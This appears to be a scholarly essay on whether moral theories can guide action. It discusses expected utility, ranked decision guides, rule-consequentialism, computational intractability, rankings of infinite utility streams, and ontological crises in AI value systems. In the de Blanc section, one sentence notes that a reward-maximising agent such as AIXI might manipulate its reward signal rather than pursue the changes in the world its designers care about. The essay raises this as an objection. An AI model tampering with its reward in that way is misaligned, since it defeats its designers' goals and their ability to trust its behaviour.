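This reply goes too far. If Jill guesses which drug will have the best actual result, she will guess B or C, since she knows it isn't A. If she makes even a very rough estimate of expected utility, she will choose A. The rough version of one principle can be a much better guide than the rough version of another. But Feldman is right that she can't apply the exact formula, and anyone who rejects theories for being impractical should reject the expected-utility theory too.

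Feldman also denies that maximizing expected utility is what makes a person blameless. Suppose a doctor who has been drinking keeps getting his sums wrong, gives up and hands the patient the first bottle he finds in a drawer of free samples. By luck, it is the treatment with the highest expected utility. Another doctor checks his figures twice but prescribes the wrong treatment because solar radiation has made his calculator malfunction. We would blame only the first. Nor does an agent have to *believe* that he is maximizing expected utility to be blameless. A young man who follows his rabbi's advice on a minor religious matter may be blameless without ever having heard of expected utility. Depending on the case, Feldman advises people who want to avoid blame to consult an expert, follow conventional morality, flip a coin or, occasionally, calculate.

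### Ranked decision guides

Smith, too, thinks that no single guide suits everyone. She proposes ranking the guides and having each agent follow the highest-ranked one they can use. The top guide repeats the criterion of right and wrong. The second recommends maximizing expected value, the ones below it require less and less information, and the last permits any option. Smith does not complete the ranking or claim that she could.

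The order of the guides affects what an agent does. Smith's examples of guides include "Do what is most likely to be objectively right", the rule that fails in Jill's case. Jill could easily use it, and she arrives at A only because maximizing expected value ranks higher. An agent must also choose a guide because she thinks it suits her moral theory. Smith imagines a mayor, Katya, whose moral code requires her to cut the city's budget in the least damaging way. She can't tell whether cutting education or public transportation would do less damage. Her predecessor cut transportation and won reelection, and she could copy him. But if she does so because she thinks it suits egoism, she is applying egoism rather than her moral code.

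The blog post *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012) objects to the attempt to provide guidance for everyone. Incompetent agents will often act badly, so instructions simple enough for any of them to follow will be instructions to act badly. According to the post, a decision procedure should specify what it is rational to do given the evidence, and some people's inability to respond to evidence is not a flaw in the theory. The objection is strongest at the bottom of Smith's ranking, because an agent who can use only the guide that permits everything gets about as much help as Molly.

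An agent may also be uncertain how to rank the guides. Smith therefore adds a ranked series of precepts for ranking the guides, then maxims for ranking the precepts, counsels for ranking the maxims, and so on without end. The agent gets her answer at whatever level she stops being uncertain. Graham doubts that she will usually reach such a level, because people tend to become less sure as questions become more abstract. Smith concedes that some agents are uncertain at every level and that her theory gives them no guidance. Clarke-Doane (2021) reports in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism* that Smith takes comfort in the thought that they are rare, a "tiny minority" of "deeper thinkers". If even this elaborate structure leaves some people without guidance, universal usability is probably too much to require of a true theory.

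### Thinking at two levels

Some consequentialists accept that their criterion is a poor guide and offer people another way to make decisions. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) describes a day on which he has promised to take his children on a river picnic, but an old friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. People thinking at what Hare calls the intuitive level rely on fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as "keep your promises". Two such principles conflict here, and it would be circular to settle the conflict by another intuition. He has to move to the critical level and look for a judgment he could accept about every exactly similar situation, including those in which he is the friend or one of the children. Hare argues that only a judgment that does the best, all in all, for everyone involved will pass this test, and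 that an act utilitarian would reach the same judgment.

Hare imagines an archangel, with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who could do all its moral thinking at the critical level. People cannot do all their moral thinking this way. They can only learn principles of limited complexity, and those principles have to be general enough to fit new situations. Someone who approached every situation afresh would be like a driver who had to work out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. People are also inclined to "cook" their critical thinking in their own favor, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie does a great deal of good.

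For this reason Hare wants the simple principles firmly built into people's characters. He dislikes the term "rules of thumb" because a navigator who departs from one feels no compunction. Hare imagines smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards. He would be quite sure that he ought to lie but would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he didn't. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday principles conflict far more often than Hare supposes, and that often we have no ready-made principle. If so, people must very often leave the intuitive level and think critically, and much of the impracticality returns.

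Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, focuses more on motives. He begins with a hedonist who wants the happiest possible life. Thinking constantly about his own happiness would probably spoil his friendships and make him less happy. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. The player takes a professional's advice to devote himself to the game for its own sake, and he plays better and enjoys it more. He has not deceived himself, because he still wants to win and would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't worked.

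A "sophisticated" hedonist treats friendship in the same way. He does things for his friends because he cares about them, but he would act differently if doing so were incompatible with leading the happiest life open to him. A sophisticated consequentialist is motivated in the same way, except that the overall good takes the place of his own happiness. In Railton's example, Juan looks after his wife because he loves her. He need not think about the overall good when he does so, provided that he would live differently if his way of life conflicted with it.

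Railton goes further and suggests that the happiest people may be those who reject hedonism in every form and would knowingly give up some happiness for other values. If so, a sophisticated hedonist would have a reason to stop believing in hedonism. Railton says this would not refute hedonism as a criterion, even if the hedonist never consulted it again, because he would be changing his beliefs in order to meet it.

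### Doing wrong by the right procedure

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, agrees that consequentialists should not make everyday decisions by calculating. One of his reasons is that doing so would undermine trust. If we knew that other people would steal from us or break their promises whenever they convinced themselves it was for the best, we would put much of our effort into protecting ourselves. Nearly all consequentialists therefore recommend deciding by rules against lying, stealing and the like, with an exception for preventing disasters. Hooker objects to act-consequentialists, who give these rules a role in deciding what to do but none in what makes an act right.

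Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, nobody saw you go, and no disaster threatens, so you follow the rule against lying and admit it. Your boss is annoyed, and things are tense between you for a while. A lie would have had better consequences, so according to act-consequentialism you acted wrongly. Hooker finds it paradoxical to condemn an act the agent chose by the procedure the theory recommends.

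Act-consequentialists reply that we should assess decision procedures, acts and blame separately. The best decision procedure is the one that does the most good, the right act is the one that does the most good, and we should blame someone if and only if blaming them does the most good. Hooker grants that this view is consistent, but it implies that we might have to blame someone who both followed the recommended procedure and did the right thing, which he calls extremely counterintuitive.

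They could instead say that blame is appropriate only for wrong acts done without an adequate excuse, and count following the right procedure as an excuse. That works well if you did not know that the lie would be better. It is harder to accept if, as Hooker also supposes, you worked out on the spot that lying had the higher expected value. Hare's account of character helps here. A person with a firm disposition to honesty can't switch it off whenever honesty is slightly inconvenient, and the disposition would be worth less if she could. She does the wrong thing because of a disposition she is right to have. This still sounds odd, but much less odd than blaming her for doing the right thing.

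Hooker removes the conflict by changing the criterion. On his rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread internalization would have the greatest expected value. Telling your boss the truth is then right. Critics call this incoherent because it requires people to keep a rule even when breaking it would do more good, which seems a strange requirement for a consequentialist. Hooker answers that he accepts the theory because it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do, and that his argument for it does not start from a commitment to doing the most good. His criterion is not much easier to apply from first principles, though. You can follow the rule against lying, but showing that it belongs to the best code would require estimating what would happen if a whole society internalized each of the alternatives.

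### Knowing what one ought to do, and deciding

Clarke-Doane thinks that looking for a universally usable theory is a mistake. He argues that no theory is usable in the sense most relevant to action, even by someone who knows every moral fact. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community might use the word "ought" for a different property, call it *ought\**, and perhaps we ought\* not to kill the one. An agent who knows all this can still wonder whether to do what she ought or what she ought\*. Pointing out that she ought to do what she ought doesn't help, because she also ought\* to do what she ought\*. Even without a rival property, she could still ask whether to let facts about what she ought to do govern her behavior.

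He concludes that what to do is not a question of fact. An intention or some similar attitude settles the question, and no belief can. He thinks this offers some comfort to Smith's deeper thinkers. Smith fears that people who are uncertain at every level lose their autonomy, but moral skeptics plainly still deliberate and make decisions.

Smith mentions in her book that deliberation might not end in a belief, and says that nothing in her argument seems to depend on this. Clarke-Doane thinks it matters a great deal, and considers two replies Smith might make. The first is that he has only rediscovered that people can judge that they ought to do something without feeling moved to do it. He answers that his agent is not weak-willed and is still deliberating. The second is that "what to do" just means "what one ought to do", so no further question remains. He answers that the further question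 seems intelligible, and that even if it isn't, we still have to settle it.

Smith's 2012 paper supports a more direct response. Smith defines using a principle as deriving a prescription from it, which is separate from choosing to act on the prescription. An observant Jew who gives in to temptation and eats a pork chop has still used the dietary law to work out that eating it is forbidden. Clarke-Doane allows that an agent can meet Smith's definition and still wonder whether to be guided by the theory, so his conclusion is compatible with hers. Mayor Katya has already decided to follow her moral code, but she still needs a decision guide to work out which budget to cut.

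## Criteria too slow to compute, impossible to compute or impossible to write down

Smith wrote her decision guides for people who lack information. But even an agent who knew every relevant fact could be unable to apply a formal criterion, because the calculation would take longer than a lifetime, because no algorithm can carry it out, or because nobody can state the criterion explicitly.

### Too many combinations

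In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) uses a salad bar to introduce slow calculations. Suppose you can score each ingredient's taste from −10 to 10. A quick way to make a salad is to visit each ingredient once and take everything with a positive score, so 1,000 ingredients require 1,000 visits. But this method may combine sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which can be disgusting together even if each is delicious alone. Jill has the same problem if she combines drugs, since drugs that are safe alone may be dangerous together.

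To be sure of finding the best salad, you could consider every combination. From n ingredients you can make 2^n − 1 salads. For a bar with 30 ingredients, that is 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one per second. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (The paper mistakenly gives 37 billion years for 60 ingredients, which is the time needed at one salad per second.) Each extra ingredient doubles the work, so a machine that is a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

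Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. They count steps instead of seconds so that the answer doesn't depend on the machine. The quick method runs in polynomial time, but going through every salad does not, because 2^n eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

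Whether a better method could exist depends on how we specify the values. Suppose you can learn the value of a salad only by tasting it, and tasting one gives you no information about any other. Then we can show, without relying on unproved assumptions, that no algorithm can avoid an exhaustive search, because any salad you skip might be the best one.

Most values we care about have more structure. Suppose each ingredient has a score, each pair of ingredients has a bonus or a penalty, and the value of a salad is the total. With 30 ingredients, 465 numbers determine the values of all billion salads. An algorithm might exploit patterns in those numbers to find the best salad without checking every salad. No known algorithm does this quickly in all cases, though nobody has proved that none can.

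The evidence against a fast algorithm is indirect. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there a salad that scores 50 or more?" is in NP because you can check a proposed salad by adding up its score. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the best salad from the 465 numbers is one case of a general problem, for n ingredients, that is NP-hard. Finding a group of a given size in a social network whose members are all friends with each other is also NP-hard. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of 300 Facebook users.

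If P and NP are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Most experts believe they are different, but the question is still open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for the belief. Many people have looked for fast algorithms for these problems and failed, and a fast algorithm for any one of the hardest problems in NP would lead to fast algorithms for all the others. The post says neither reason is a proof.

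Stenseke does not separate the two kinds of salad problem. The paper allows any value function, but it derives the difficulty from an NP-hard problem about adding up a short list of numbers. The distinction matters for ethics. Finding the best outcome is known to require an exhaustive search if an outcome's value is an arbitrary function of its parts, but the difficulty depends on an unproved conjecture if the value follows from a manageable number of principles.

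### Planning, prediction and rules

The number of plans a consequentialist has to compare grows exponentially with the number of days she plans ahead. Someone with ten options a day has 10^20 possible plans for the next 20 days. She also has to work out what each plan would probably lead to, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in a network of causes and effects is NP-hard in general. Stenseke adds that the problem is harder because agents can observe only part of a changing environment.

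Following rules can be just as hard. Suppose a man planning a family reunion accepts a long list of duties, each involving three guests, such as "if you invite Ann and Ben, you must also invite Cleo". He can quickly check whether a given guest list fulfills every duty. Finding out whether any possible guest list fulfills them all is the 3-SAT problem, which is among the hardest in NP. To follow a rule against doing anything that will lead to an innocent person's death, he would have to make the same predictions as a consequentialist. Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning, finds similar difficulties there, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

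NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and an agent may never meet the worst case or need an exact solution. Suppose a charity has a fixed budget and a list of projects that don't affect one another. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a selection whose total value is within 1 percent of the best. If instead some of the projects exclude each other and the charity wants to carry out as many as possible, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even 1 percent of the largest possible number in every case, unless P equals NP. So finding a good enough solution is sometimes easy and sometimes as hard as finding the best one, depending on the problem.

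### What the 2026 refutation changed

Stenseke describes the running times of intractable problems as exponential or worse, but NP-hardness alone does not imply that a problem requires exponential time. Finding the shortest tour of n cities on a flat map is NP-hard, yet the best algorithms take a number of steps that grows like 2 to a multiple of √n, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than exponential.

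Theorists who wanted to claim more relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables, or guests in the reunion example. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released a refutation of its own. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the input multiplied by

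2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn, however small c is. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. It is 1 when n is 65,536 and still 0.5 when n is 2^256, or about 10^77, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical programs for such problems already use.

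This does not help the man planning the reunion, but it changes what we can infer from an NP-hardness result. If P differs from NP, an agent with an NP-hard criterion has no polynomial-time method that always works, but it does not follow that she needs exponential time. The argument about tasting salads does not depend on the hypothesis, and it would hold even if P equaled NP.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

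A slow calculation would finish given enough time, but some questions have no general method for answering them, however long one waits. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will stop or run forever.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had such an algorithm, H, she could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs forever if H returns "stops", and it stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so there can be no such algorithm.

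The theorem rules out a general method, but people can still know the answer in particular cases. For example, a program that only prints "1" will clearly stop. Running a program also answers the question if the program stops, but waiting can't show that it never will, because a program that has run for a million years might still stop later.

Moral criteria that take account of the whole future can be impossible to compute. Patterns in the Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Suppose a criterion counts an act as right if and only if the pattern it creates never dies out. Each act is then either right or not, and the rules governing the patterns are simple and completely known, but no algorithm can classify every act correctly.

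Solomonoff's prior, which Oesterheld suggested for weighing possible goals, is uncomputable for a closely related reason. Ray Solomonoff devised it in the 1960s as a general way of assigning probabilities to data before seeing any. Imagine writing a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the program's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

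where |p| is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out any program that merely adds bits to a shorter one that already produces x.) Short programs carry the most weight, so strings with a simple pattern are more probable than irregular ones. To calculate M(x) exactly, one would have to know of every program that is still running whether it will ever produce x, and no algorithm can determine that in general.

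We can approximate M(x) by running all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p produces x. Suppose that after a week, programs with a total weight of 0.30 have produced x, programs with a weight of 0.45 have produced something else, and the remaining 0.25 have not produced enough output to tell. Then M(x) lies between 0.30 and 0.55. The lower bound can only rise, and with enough time it gets arbitrarily close to M(x). The upper bound may never come down to M(x), because some programs will run forever without producing anything more.

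So an approximation gives a lower bound that eventually converges to the true value, but the current figure may not be close, because a short program with a lot of weight might still produce x later. An agent usually wants to know which of two hypotheses is more probable. If the running total is 0.30 for one and 0.28 for the other, their order may still reverse, and the totals don't show when a reversal is no longer possible.

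The agent could instead consider only programs up to a certain length and stop each after a fixed number of steps. This gives a computable prior, but one that assigns no weight to any hypothesis that takes longer to run. Solomonoff proved that if data come from any computable random process, the total squared error of predictions based on his full prior has a finite expected value. The shortened prior lacks this guarantee. It is also slow to compute, since there are 2^100 programs of 100 bits alone. Using it in Oesterheld's formula would create a new criterion, which might rank histories differently.

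### Infinitely many generations

M(x) is uncomputable, but it does have an exact definition. Economists who study the distant future have found requirements that some ranking provably satisfies although nobody can define one that does. Let x = (x_1, x_2, x_3, …) be a utility stream, where x_t is the utility of generation t. Two requirements on a ranking of such streams seem modest:

- **Pareto:** if every generation is at least as well off in x as in y, and at least one is better off, then x is better than y.
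- **Finite anonymity:** rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream exactly as good as before.

*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) connects anonymity with a long utilitarian tradition, including Henry Sidgwick's view that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness. *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility* (Lauwers, 2010) shows that anonymity cannot extend to every infinite rearrangement. The streams (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) and (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) both contain infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and anonymity over all rearrangements would rank them equally. But Pareto ranks the second stream higher, because generation 1 is better off in it and everyone else is equally well off.

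Simply adding up the utilities doesn't work, because many streams have infinite totals. Discounting later generations makes the totals finite but violates anonymity, and it can have ugly results. In an example of Lauwers's, every generation can have a utility of 0.2 if they all use a forest sparingly. Alternatively, the first n generations can leave the forest alone and the next n can cut as much as possible. Those n generations then have a utility of 1, the forest dies, and everyone else gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation and n = 69, destroying the forest scores 0.25 and preserving it scores 0.20. (The scores are scaled so that a constant stream scores its own constant value.)

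The overtaking criterion avoids discounting. It ranks x above y if, from some generation onwards, the running total of x is always higher. Preserving the forest overtakes destroying it at generation 346, when the running total for preserving it passes 69. The criterion satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity and can be written down, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as the streams A = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) and B = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …).

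| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Running total of B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The lead changes at every generation, so neither stream overtakes the other.

We can't settle whether A is better than B by rearranging neighboring generations. If we exchange generations 1 and 2 in A, then 3 and 4, and so on, we get (0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), which is worse than B by Pareto. But if we leave generation 1 where it is and exchange 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and so on, we get (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), which is better than B. Each rearrangement seems to leave A equally good, since no utility moves by more than one place, but if both did, A would be both worse and better than B.

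Lauwers favors a convention called fixed-step anonymity, which allows infinite rearrangements only within blocks of a fixed length, counted from generation 1. Under this convention B is better. But the verdict depends on where the count starts. If we add one earlier generation that is equally well off in both streams, the blocks shift and A becomes better. Lauwers also proves that allowing as many such rearrangements as Pareto permits leads to a set with no explicit description.

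Ordinary infinite sums can depend on order too. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … adds up to about 0.69, but if we take two positive terms for every negative one, the same numbers add up to about 1.04. Bernhard Riemann showed in the nineteenth century that reordering such a series can produce any total. Generations have a natural order in time, but people scattered through an infinite space have no such order, and neither do the structures in Oesterheld's total. Anyone who wants to add them up may first have to choose an order.

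### A ranking that nobody can define

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete ranking satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity. As Zame explains, the proof starts with a partial ranking that places y above x if some finite rearrangement of y is better than x by Pareto. It then uses a lemma that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, by which every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. The proof therefore doesn't help to rank A and B, since some of the complete rankings put A first and others put B first.

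Zame proved that the axiom of choice cannot be avoided here. The argument is simplest if each generation's utility is either 0 or 1. A separate toss of a fair coin sets each generation's utility in each of two streams, and we suppose that there is a definite probability that the first stream ranks above the second.

1. Finite rearrangements never affect the ranking. By a theorem of probability called the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability must therefore be 0 or 1.
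2. By symmetry, the second stream has the same probability of ranking above the first. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so they are both 0, and the streams are almost certain to be equally good.
3. It follows that there is some particular stream z such that a random stream is almost certain to be exactly as good as z.
4. Now reverse the first coin toss of a random stream. The result is still a random stream, so it is also almost certain to be exactly as good as z. But by Pareto, reversing the toss made the stream either better or worse.

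This is a contradiction, so the probability does not exist and the ranking is, in mathematical terms, non-measurable. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the existence of a non-measurable set of real numbers cannot be proved from axioms that include only a weak form of the axiom of choice, though these axioms are sufficient for nearly all of economics and classical analysis. So they cannot prove that a complete ranking satisfying both conditions exists. Zame also showed that, even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a definition of a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it satisfies both conditions. Lauwers independently reached a similar conclusion using a different kind of set that nobody can construct.

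Strictly speaking, this is a limit on what the standard axioms can prove. If we added Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility, we could define a suitable ranking. But we would need a reason to believe that axiom, and it would be strange if our duties to future generations depended on it.

Zame's paper also contains a false theorem, which says that such rankings treat almost all pairs of streams as equally good. If true, it would have seemed to make them useless for another reason. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction by Greinecker and Nielsen with the same title as Zame's paper, proves that some ranking satisfies both conditions and has ties only between finite rearrangements of the same stream, so two random streams almost certainly don't tie. Zame assumed that if two sets contain no measurable part with positive probability, their union doesn't either, which is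 true of measurable sets but not of sets in general. The four-step argument survives because it assumes that the ranking is measurable and derives a contradiction. A ranking of this kind can therefore place one stream above the other in almost every pair, although nobody can consult it to learn which one it ranks higher.

### Explicit rankings and what they cost

Explicit rankings become possible if we weaken the requirements and limit the possible utility levels. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) keep finite anonymity but weaken the Pareto requirement, so that a stream must rank higher if no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that an explicit formula exists if the possible utility levels do not include a sequence ordered like the integers, which goes on forever in both directions.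 The levels 0, 1, 2, 3, … qualify because no sequence of them decreases forever. The numbers between 0 and 1 do not qualify because they include … 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 …, so every ranking that meets the two requirements for these levels is non-constructive.

When the levels are 0, 1, 2, 3, …, their method first counts the generations at level 0, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are finite and equal, it compares the counts at level 1, and so on. If both streams have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they tie. A and B therefore tie, since each has infinitely many generations at 0. The method is clear, but hard to accept as an account of what is good. Raising one generation from 0 to 2 makes no difference if infinitely many others remain at 0. A stream with one generation at 0 and all the rest at 1,000 ranks below a stream in which everyone is at 1.

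Dubey and Laguzzi's *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) instead keeps Pareto in full and replaces anonymity with Strong Equity. Strong Equity applies when a choice affects only two generations, their interests conflict, and one of them is worse off than the other under either option. It then favors the option that is better for the worse-off generation. For the levels 0, 1, 2, 3, …, the paper gives an explicit ranking. It compares two streams by the first generation that is at level 0 in one and above 0 in the other, and favors the stream in which that generation is above 0. If there is no such generation, it repeats the test with "at or below level 1", and so on. This ranks A above B because generation 1 has 1 in A and 0 in B. It also ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 0, …), only because the fortunate generation comes earlier.

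An explicit ranking of streams may still not assign them numbers, which an agent needs to calculate expected utility when she is unsure which stream her act will produce. Even when suitable numbers exist, it may be impossible to write them down. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that if the utility levels are the integers, a numerical function satisfying Strong Equity exists but has no explicit description.

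Lauwers urges care in interpreting such results, because economists rely on non-constructive proofs elsewhere too. An agent also needs a complete ranking only of the streams she can bring about, not of all conceivable streams. She may doubt, too, that the future is infinite. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of being the last, the expected totals of A and B are finite, about 99.503 and 99.497, so A is slightly better. Later generations count for less in this calculation, as they do under discounting, but only because they are less likely to exist. But if the agent gives any positive probability to a future that never ends, her calculation must again include infinite streams.

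## Identifying welfare in the physical world

The rankings of infinite streams take each generation's utility as given. To apply one, somebody would have to work out who is in the physical world and how well they are doing. Oesterheld attempts this with a formula that counts every physical structure, but he wrote it for cellular automata, not for our universe. Most criteria have some version of this problem, because people state them in terms of their current world model, and world models change.

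### When the world model changes

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls such a change an ontological crisis ("ontology" is his word for a world model). Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined and may not appear at all. The agent can't evaluate anything until someone decides what its goal means in the new model.

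One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. The same objection applies to a moral criterion, since someone who wants there to be less suffering does not just want to see less of it.

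De Blanc instead keeps the old utility function, U₀, and looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The correspondence can be partial, so φ gives each new state s a set of probabilities over old states s′. The new utility function is

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) × U₀(s′), summed over all old states s′.

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc considers only models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. He wants the map to depend on this structure and not on how anyone has labelled the states. He therefore looks for φ together with a map in the opposite direction, φ⁻¹, such that each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the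 old model, let the old model predict what happens, and translate the result back. The best pair of maps brings these roundabout predictions as close as possible to the direct ones, by minimising

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over states. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it equals Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the two are the same and grows as q gives less probability to what really happens. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both A terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The paper's text describes the version above.)

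### Four cells or five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. A simple search program, which started from random maps and improved them step by step, produced the map below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, under which each step away from the left end is worth 1.

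| New cell | Old cell | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect, but the maps are not perfect. Moving right from cell 3 always takes the agent to cell 4, yet the roundabout prediction gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 percent, with 50 percent for the right end and 14 percent for staying in cell 3.

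De Blanc describes the method as "ad-hoc" and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. The search also found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve, and he reports the best of ten runs. He could have measured the distance between predictions differently, or given the observations more weight than the movements, and either choice might have changed the agent's goal in a less tidy example.

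The main difficulty would remain even with a better search. The old utility function doesn't show whether the agent was supposed to want "the right end" or "three steps from the left end", because in the old corridor they were the same cell. In the new corridor they are different cells. De Blanc admits that, at a stretch, the agent might reasonably stop one cell short of the end. His method favors the end because of how the corridor is built, regardless of what the designers intended. The last column of the table has the same problem, since someone who cared about the number of steps would give the right end 4, not 3.

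The method also can't preserve a distinction that makes no difference to the agent's predictions. Suppose the old model includes a sealed box that contains either a contented animal or a suffering one, and nothing the agent could do or observe would depend on which it is. A map that swaps the two states scores as well as one that doesn't, even though the two states have opposite utilities.

Physicists rarely have to rely on structure alone, because when they adopt a new theory, they usually also learn how the old quantities arise from it. They know what temperature is in quantum physics, for example, but nobody has a comparable account of pain.

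### Valuing events instead of worlds

The crisis arises because the utility function applies to states of a particular model. Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that it never needed to be defined this way. He criticises a view he calls reductive utility. It holds that a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and that some algorithm can compute that number. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, her utility function must include a way to detect them in arrangements of quarks. The view also implies that someone who knew every physical fact about a world could not be morally uncertain about how good it was.

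Demski also thinks the demand for computability excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a button, and −10 if you never do. An algorithm that reads the history of the world day by day can return 10 as soon as it finds the button pressed. If you never press it, the algorithm runs forever without returning −10.

Demski proposes a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "this hen is in pain". She need not have any complete worlds in mind, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. Her values only have to be coherent. For any events E and F,

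V(E) = P(F | E) × V(E and F) + P(not F | E) × V(E and not F).

Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.25 to never pressing the button, 0.375 to pressing it on day 1, 0.1875 to pressing it on day 2, and so on, halving each day. Her expected utility starts at 5, then falls to 2 after one day without pressing and to about −1.4 after two. She can calculate this without inspecting an infinite future. Since pressing the button guarantees 10, she should press it at once.

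In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy replies that this works only because the probabilities are so simple. Suppose coin tosses at the beginning of time determine a computer program, and someone presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can generate such a history day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program stops. Demski would rather use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted in a way that nobody can easily exploit by betting. He concedes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent using logical induction might put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it.

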